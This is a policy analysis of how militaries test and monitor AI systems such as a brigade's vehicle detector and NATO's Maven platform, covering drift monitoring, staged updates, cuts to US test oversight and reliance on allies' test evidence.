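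The National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force mentions some ordinary causes of drift, including dirty sensors, changes in the landscape and updates to a sensor's software. It also found that AI models can't reliably recognise data unlike their training data, so the brigade can't count on the detector to warn it of drift. But the brigade can track simple measurements such as the brightness of the video, the size of vehicles in the picture and the number that pass each hour. If these measurements move outside the range seen in the tests, someone should investigate, even if the detector seems to be working.

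Analysts will notice an increase in false alerts because they check each one, but missed targets are much harder to count. When one vehicle in 500 is a target, an analyst would have to review about 5,000 randomly chosen vehicles to find ten targets, and ten are too few to show a moderate change in the miss rate.

Driving the brigade's own vehicles under the drone is more efficient. With 20 passes a week and a normal miss rate of 10%, the brigade would expect two misses a week and could investigate whenever there were five or more. This threshold would cause a false alarm in about 4% of weeks, but if the miss rate rose to 30%, it would be reached in 76% of weeks. The crews should copy the opponent's latest nets and decoys, since an uncamouflaged vehicle in the open would test only for problems such as a dirty lens.

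The brigade also needs a record of incidents, including false alerts that analysts caught just in time. The record has to include hours of use, because ten incidents in 1,000 flying hours are much worse than ten in 100,000. The brigade should share the record with other units that use the same model. Otherwise each unit may dismiss an error as a fluke when all of them have had it.

It helps to decide beforehand how to respond to problems. If an ambulance appears on the list of proposed strikes, the brigade could suspend the detector that day. If misses rise after an update, it could go back to the previous version. The US manual calls for the ability to revert to earlier versions or safer modes. A rollback restores known performance, but that performance may be poor because the old version may not have been trained on the opponent's new nets. The old version may also fail with a new camera,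 so engineers should rehearse the rollback.

Another unit could begin using the alerts to choose targets, and none of these checks would reveal it. To look for this, the brigade can check who has access to the alerts and trace the information behind ten strike proposals a month. If a proposal relies on an alert that nobody checked with a second drone, someone has expanded the use of the alerts without approval.

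British rules also require monitoring, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the requirement has not yet led to concrete contract terms. It warns that a system can do well in tests and fail six months into use. If the contract ends at delivery, the army may have to negotiate a price for the repair while its units use the faulty version.

### Retraining faster than testers can test

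The British directive requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because a model can lose abilities when it learns new ones. Average scores can hide such losses. A new version might make 50 errors on the brigade's test images instead of 80, but 12 of the 50 might involve ambulances that the old version recognised.

In wartime, full tests may take too long. If the developer needs four days to retrain the detector, testers need three weeks to repeat the full trial, and the opponent changes its nets every two weeks, any version that has passed the trial will already be out of date. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended faster fielding in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument has some force here, since soldiers can die while a better detector waits for approval, but it is much weaker for an armed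 drone than for the brigade's surveillance detector.

The brigade could therefore release an update in stages:

1. Overnight, software runs the new version on thousands of stored images, including every ambulance in the collection.
2. The next day, both versions watch the same live video, and analysts look at the cases where they disagree.
3. One unit uses the new version to direct second drones.
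4. Testers complete the full trial before anyone uses the new version to guide a weapon.

Comparing the two versions saves a lot of time. In 12 hours, about 7,200 vehicles pass under one drone. If the versions disagree about 2% of them, analysts can check all 144 cases in 72 minutes. The comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, so it can't replace the stored images or the full trial.

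The stored images also lose value as developers learn what is in them. The US manual requires an independent test set that developers never see and that should grow over time. The brigade should add images of new nets and decoys to its own set every month, and keep the older images to detect whether the system has lost abilities it once had.

### Who has the capacity to test

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that wrote the US manual, gives the Pentagon and Congress an independent view of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, less than six months after the office wrote the manual, Hegseth cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He said that the office had redundant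 functions and that the change would save $300 million a year.

Staffing has since partly recovered. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, counts 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The drop includes programmes that had finished testing or merged and others that the Pentagon had cancelled, so it is not a count of active weapons that lost oversight.

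The loss of expertise may matter more than the overall size of the cuts. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that there were gaps in electronic warfare expertise. They also had trouble getting central test data for about two months after the office lost its contractors, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished the directorate that covered emerging technologies. However, new cyber and space units regained staff faster than most.

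The armed services run most of the tests, and the office checks their plans and results. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The audit found an increased risk of undocumented faults but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. With less oversight, such a case would also be harder to find.

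The biggest gap in the office's oversight is in fast programmes. In February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps so that new equipment reaches units sooner. Staff warned that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. An AI system that developers update every few weeks would suit a fast route, but would also need frequent independent tests.

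Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. As of May 2026, the office had not delivered a report Congress wanted on the effects of the cuts. It published its annual report in March, but by 31 July it had removed all its public annual reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) also reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

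## Relying on an ally's system or test results

Most NATO members have too few testers to assess every system they use, so they have good reason to share the work. If the US Army has already tested a vehicle detector, the Latvian brigade could save months by accepting the American results. But the US Army approved the detector for an American unit's task, terrain and opponent, and the brigade needs to know whether the detector suits its own.

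Some of the differences are legal. Latvia has to carry out its own Article 36 review of a new weapon, regardless of what American lawyers concluded. Rules of engagement can differ too. An American unit in an empty desert might tolerate false alerts that Latvian soldiers could not accept near villages in their own country.

### Predicting an error rate in a new place

Suppose American testers report that the detector misses 8% of targets, well within the brigade's limit of 15%, and also share the results for each kind of terrain. The numbers in this example are invented.

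| Terrain | Miss rate | Share of targets in the American test | Share expected in Latvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| Villages | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Forest edge | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall miss rate | | 8% | 16% |

Multiplying each miss rate by the corresponding Latvian share and adding the results gives an overall miss rate of 16%, so the detector would probably fail. The brigade would have accepted the detector if it had seen only the overall test figure.

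The calculation assumes that the detector works equally well at the edge of an American forest and a Latvian one. The brigade can check this by driving a launcher past the drone 40 times in Latvian forest. At a 25% miss rate, it should expect about ten misses, and 16 or more would occur less than 3% of the time. If the true rate in Latvia were 50%, the brigade would see at least 16 misses 92% of the time. If it were 35%, the brigade would see 16 or more in fewer than a third of such tests. So a small local test can reveal a large difference but would usually miss a moderate one.

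### What the brigade needs, and why an ally might refuse

| Evidence | How the brigade would use it | Why the ally might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended use | To see which uses and conditions the approval excludes | It may reveal military plans |
| Test conditions | To find differences in terrain, cameras and traffic | Test images may reveal what a secret sensor can see |
| Failures by subgroup | To recalculate error rates for its own area | An opponent could use them to choose hiding places |
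| Red-team findings | To learn which attacks work and what they cost | They may amount to instructions for an attack |
| Version history | To confirm that it has the version the ally tested | The developer may regard its training methods as trade secrets |

Allies have good reason to worry about leaks. If each of NATO's 32 members had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 48%.

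Allies can share some of the evidence without handing over everything. The brigade could send its own images to an American laboratory, which would run the detector and return only the results, but the images would show the Americans what Latvian drones watch. The US Army could instead lend the brigade a sealed computer that runs the detector without revealing the model, though the Army would have to limit the number of images so that nobody could use the outputs to build a copy. For red-team findings, it might be enough for the brigade to know that a €100 pattern hid a launcher on 35% of passes, without seeing the pattern.

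### NATO's purchase of Maven

In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, a system that a member already used, from the US company Palantir. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, lists the intended uses as intelligence fusion (combining information from many sources), targeting, battlefield awareness, planning and faster decisions. These uses cover much of what a military headquarters does. NATO may have more precise requirements in private, but a tester could not derive a pass mark from the public list.

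NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven software took six months and involved no competing bids. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) quotes a representative of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, who said Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". This record is useful evidence that the software runs and connects to military networks, but weaker evidence about missed targets, because units seldom find out what their software missed. Its value also depends on what the nine countries used Maven for, since experience with tracking supplies would reveal little about choosing targets.

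NATO has since done more testing. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes extensive tests over the previous year, including during a large exercise. Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and the communications agency confirmed that it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which uses it. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, said this allowed NATO to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

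Security clearance means the board considers the system safe to connect to secret data. It doesn't show how often the system mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher. Meeting the requirements could show that only if they include error limits. NATO does not appear to have published error rates for its version, results by terrain or type of target, red-team findings, or an assessment against its six principles. The announcement describes testing only one function in the exercise, automating exercise scripts and the opposing force's responses, which is very different from proposing real targets. The reported accuracy of Maven's older American image-recognition models can't substitute for the missing results, because NATO's version does much more than recognise images and can use other models.

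Maven also keeps changing. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO added more than 50 applications in 2025, about one a week. The platform can run various models, including those from France's Mistral and America's Meta. An application that summarises reports reliably with one model may omit locations with another, so NATO would learn more from testing each application with the model it uses than from testing Maven as a whole. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral Morley said after NATO had installed Maven at two of its headquarters, according to Janes.

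NATO has two advantages that many buyers lack, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. It controls all software updates, so it can keep a version unchanged while testers examine it. It can also enforce some limits on use automatically. If a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a tag in the file can keep the image out of the targeting software. The Latvian brigade could ask for the same tag on its detector's alerts to help prevent a neighbouring battalion from using them to choose targets, though someone could still read an alert and type its coordinates into another program.

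The task force's capacity is a bigger concern. It had eight people in mid-2026, when Maven had more than 10,000 users, but the task force planned to double in size and other NATO bodies also do testing. The task force's head of AI, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, wants machines to exchange data directly, so that "the human can only get involved when they have to". That would be a different use from helping an officer read reports and would need its own assessment.

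Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported on 30 November 2026 that all 32 members now have access to NATO's version of Maven. Several European countries also use Maven in their own forces, but Germany and France do not. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that their public objections are mainly about dependence on an American company. The head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, replied that customers decide whether Palantir's staff take part, and that neither the company nor the US government can switch the software off.

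Even if Mosley is right, a country can fully control its software and still not know how often that software is wrong. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) report in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that European defence ministries are seeking alternatives to Palantir. A European replacement would need the same tests.

### Shared test centres and standards

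In 2024, NATO planned an alliance-wide TEVV system that would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, its programme for defence start-ups. NATO also intended to recommend a common baseline for testing and certifying AI. DIANA now has 200 test centres, according to NATO (2026), but NATO does not appear to have published the baseline.

The clearest progress is in testing drones and defences against them. In NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), heads of government agreed to adopt new products within about 24 months and complete testing and integration within about 12. They also agreed to speed up recognition of each other's certification standards, though only voluntarily. NATO now has six test ranges, in Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands.

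Products tested at these ranges can earn a badge, which UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* (2026) describes as a mark of quality, not a formal certification. Testers score a counter-drone system from one to ten for each use, such as protecting a convoy or a border. Observers from the other ranges attend so that a test in Latvia follows the same method as one in Italy. Each badge applies to the configuration tested, and a significant change to the product reduces the badge's validity. When the article appeared, NATO and its members were still negotiating which updates count as significant.

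This design suits an assessment against intended use much better than a single pass mark would. But a score of seven for protecting convoys could combine excellent results against small drones with a poor record of recognising friendly ones, so a buyer would still need the error rates behind the score. The badge is meant to spare countries a full evaluation of their own. That is reasonable if Estonia wants to protect a similar border from similar drones, but Italy should run more tests if it wants to protect an airport in a city.

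NATO opened a marketplace for counter-drone technology in November (NATO, 2026). It planned to award the first badges by September 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*. It is unclear whether any product has a badge yet, and the scheme would not cover a headquarters platform like Maven.

Common standards for AI are less advanced. In May 2025 a working group at the European Defence Agency listed 56 standards relevant to trustworthy military AI. Most were civilian, none was a NATO standard, and standards bodies had not yet published 28 of them, though they have probably published some since. Maven complies with two NATO standards for security labels, but these cover who may see data, not whether the data is correct.

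### Whether fast adoption weakens assurance

A shared testing system is more useful if allies want the same things tested. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) doubts that they still do. It contrasts the American preference for speed with the European concern for safe and transparent integration of AI, citing the Pentagon's new AI strategy and Memorandum 11's call for faster adoption. It wants European allies to be able to use military AI without the United States and to build their own AI industry.

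The United States replies that fast adoption and careful testing can go together. The same memorandum requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including TEVV, to protect US troops. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as a move towards caution after an earlier, more hands-off policy. Faster fielding can also improve a system, because soldiers find faults that testers missed. European governments have accepted part of the argument by endorsing NATO's action plan, which calls for "embracing more acquisition and procedural risks" while keeping the Principles of Responsible Use.

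Both sides can quote the memorandum, so its wording can't settle the disagreement. Allied testers could get better evidence by retesting a sample of American systems, some fielded through fast routes and others through ordinary ones. They would repeat the conditions in the American reports and compare error rates. If the reports were equally accurate and complete for both groups, speed would not have damaged the testing. If the fast group had more missing tests or did worse than reported, ICDS's concern would be justified. The testers would have to compare similar systems, because the Pentagon might send simpler ones through the fast routes. They should also measure how long each developer takes to deliver a tested repair after a unit reports a fault, because fast programmes should be quicker at this if the American argument is right.

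No such comparison appears to exist. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office support ICDS's argument to some extent, but they don't settle it.

The Latvian brigade can choose a detector without settling the disagreement. A detailed American report on the right version is better evidence than a European approval without results. But American policy could affect what the report contains. For instance, Memorandum 11 forbids ideological bias but doesn't require error rates for different groups of people, so a European buyer that needs those rates should ask for them in the contract.

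### Accept, retest or refuse

The brigade can decide how to use an ally's evidence in four steps:

1. Confirm that the ally tested the same version, then compare the two statements of intended use line by line.
2. Accept results that do not depend on the place, the opponent or the users. Accept reported failures as warnings too, even if the conditions differ somewhat.
3. Retest everything that does depend on them, and start with the conditions most likely to cause failure.
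4. Refuse any use in which an error could kill someone if the ally will neither share the relevant results nor allow a local test. Refuse uses that national law forbids, whatever the results.

For the American detector, the decisions might look like this.

| American evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A security test found no way to alter the model's files | Accept | The brigade has the same software and computer |
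| The detector missed most launchers under nets | Accept as a warning | The brigade's opponent also has nets |
| The detector missed 8% of targets overall | Retest in forest | Latvia has more forest than the test area |
| The detector flagged none of 3,000 American ambulances | Retest | Latvian ambulances look different |
| The US Army approved it to guide a weapon, but won't share the red-team findings or allow a local test | Refuse for that use | The brigade can't tell how easily an opponent could redirect an attack |

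A country that uses Maven could apply the same steps to each application. It might accept NATO's evidence for an application that sorts messages by date, retest one that summarises reports in the country's own language, and refuse one that proposes targets without showing the underlying records. If NATO's headquarters sends a proposed target to a national unit, the message should name the application, model and version that produced it. Otherwise the unit may act on output from an application its government has refused.
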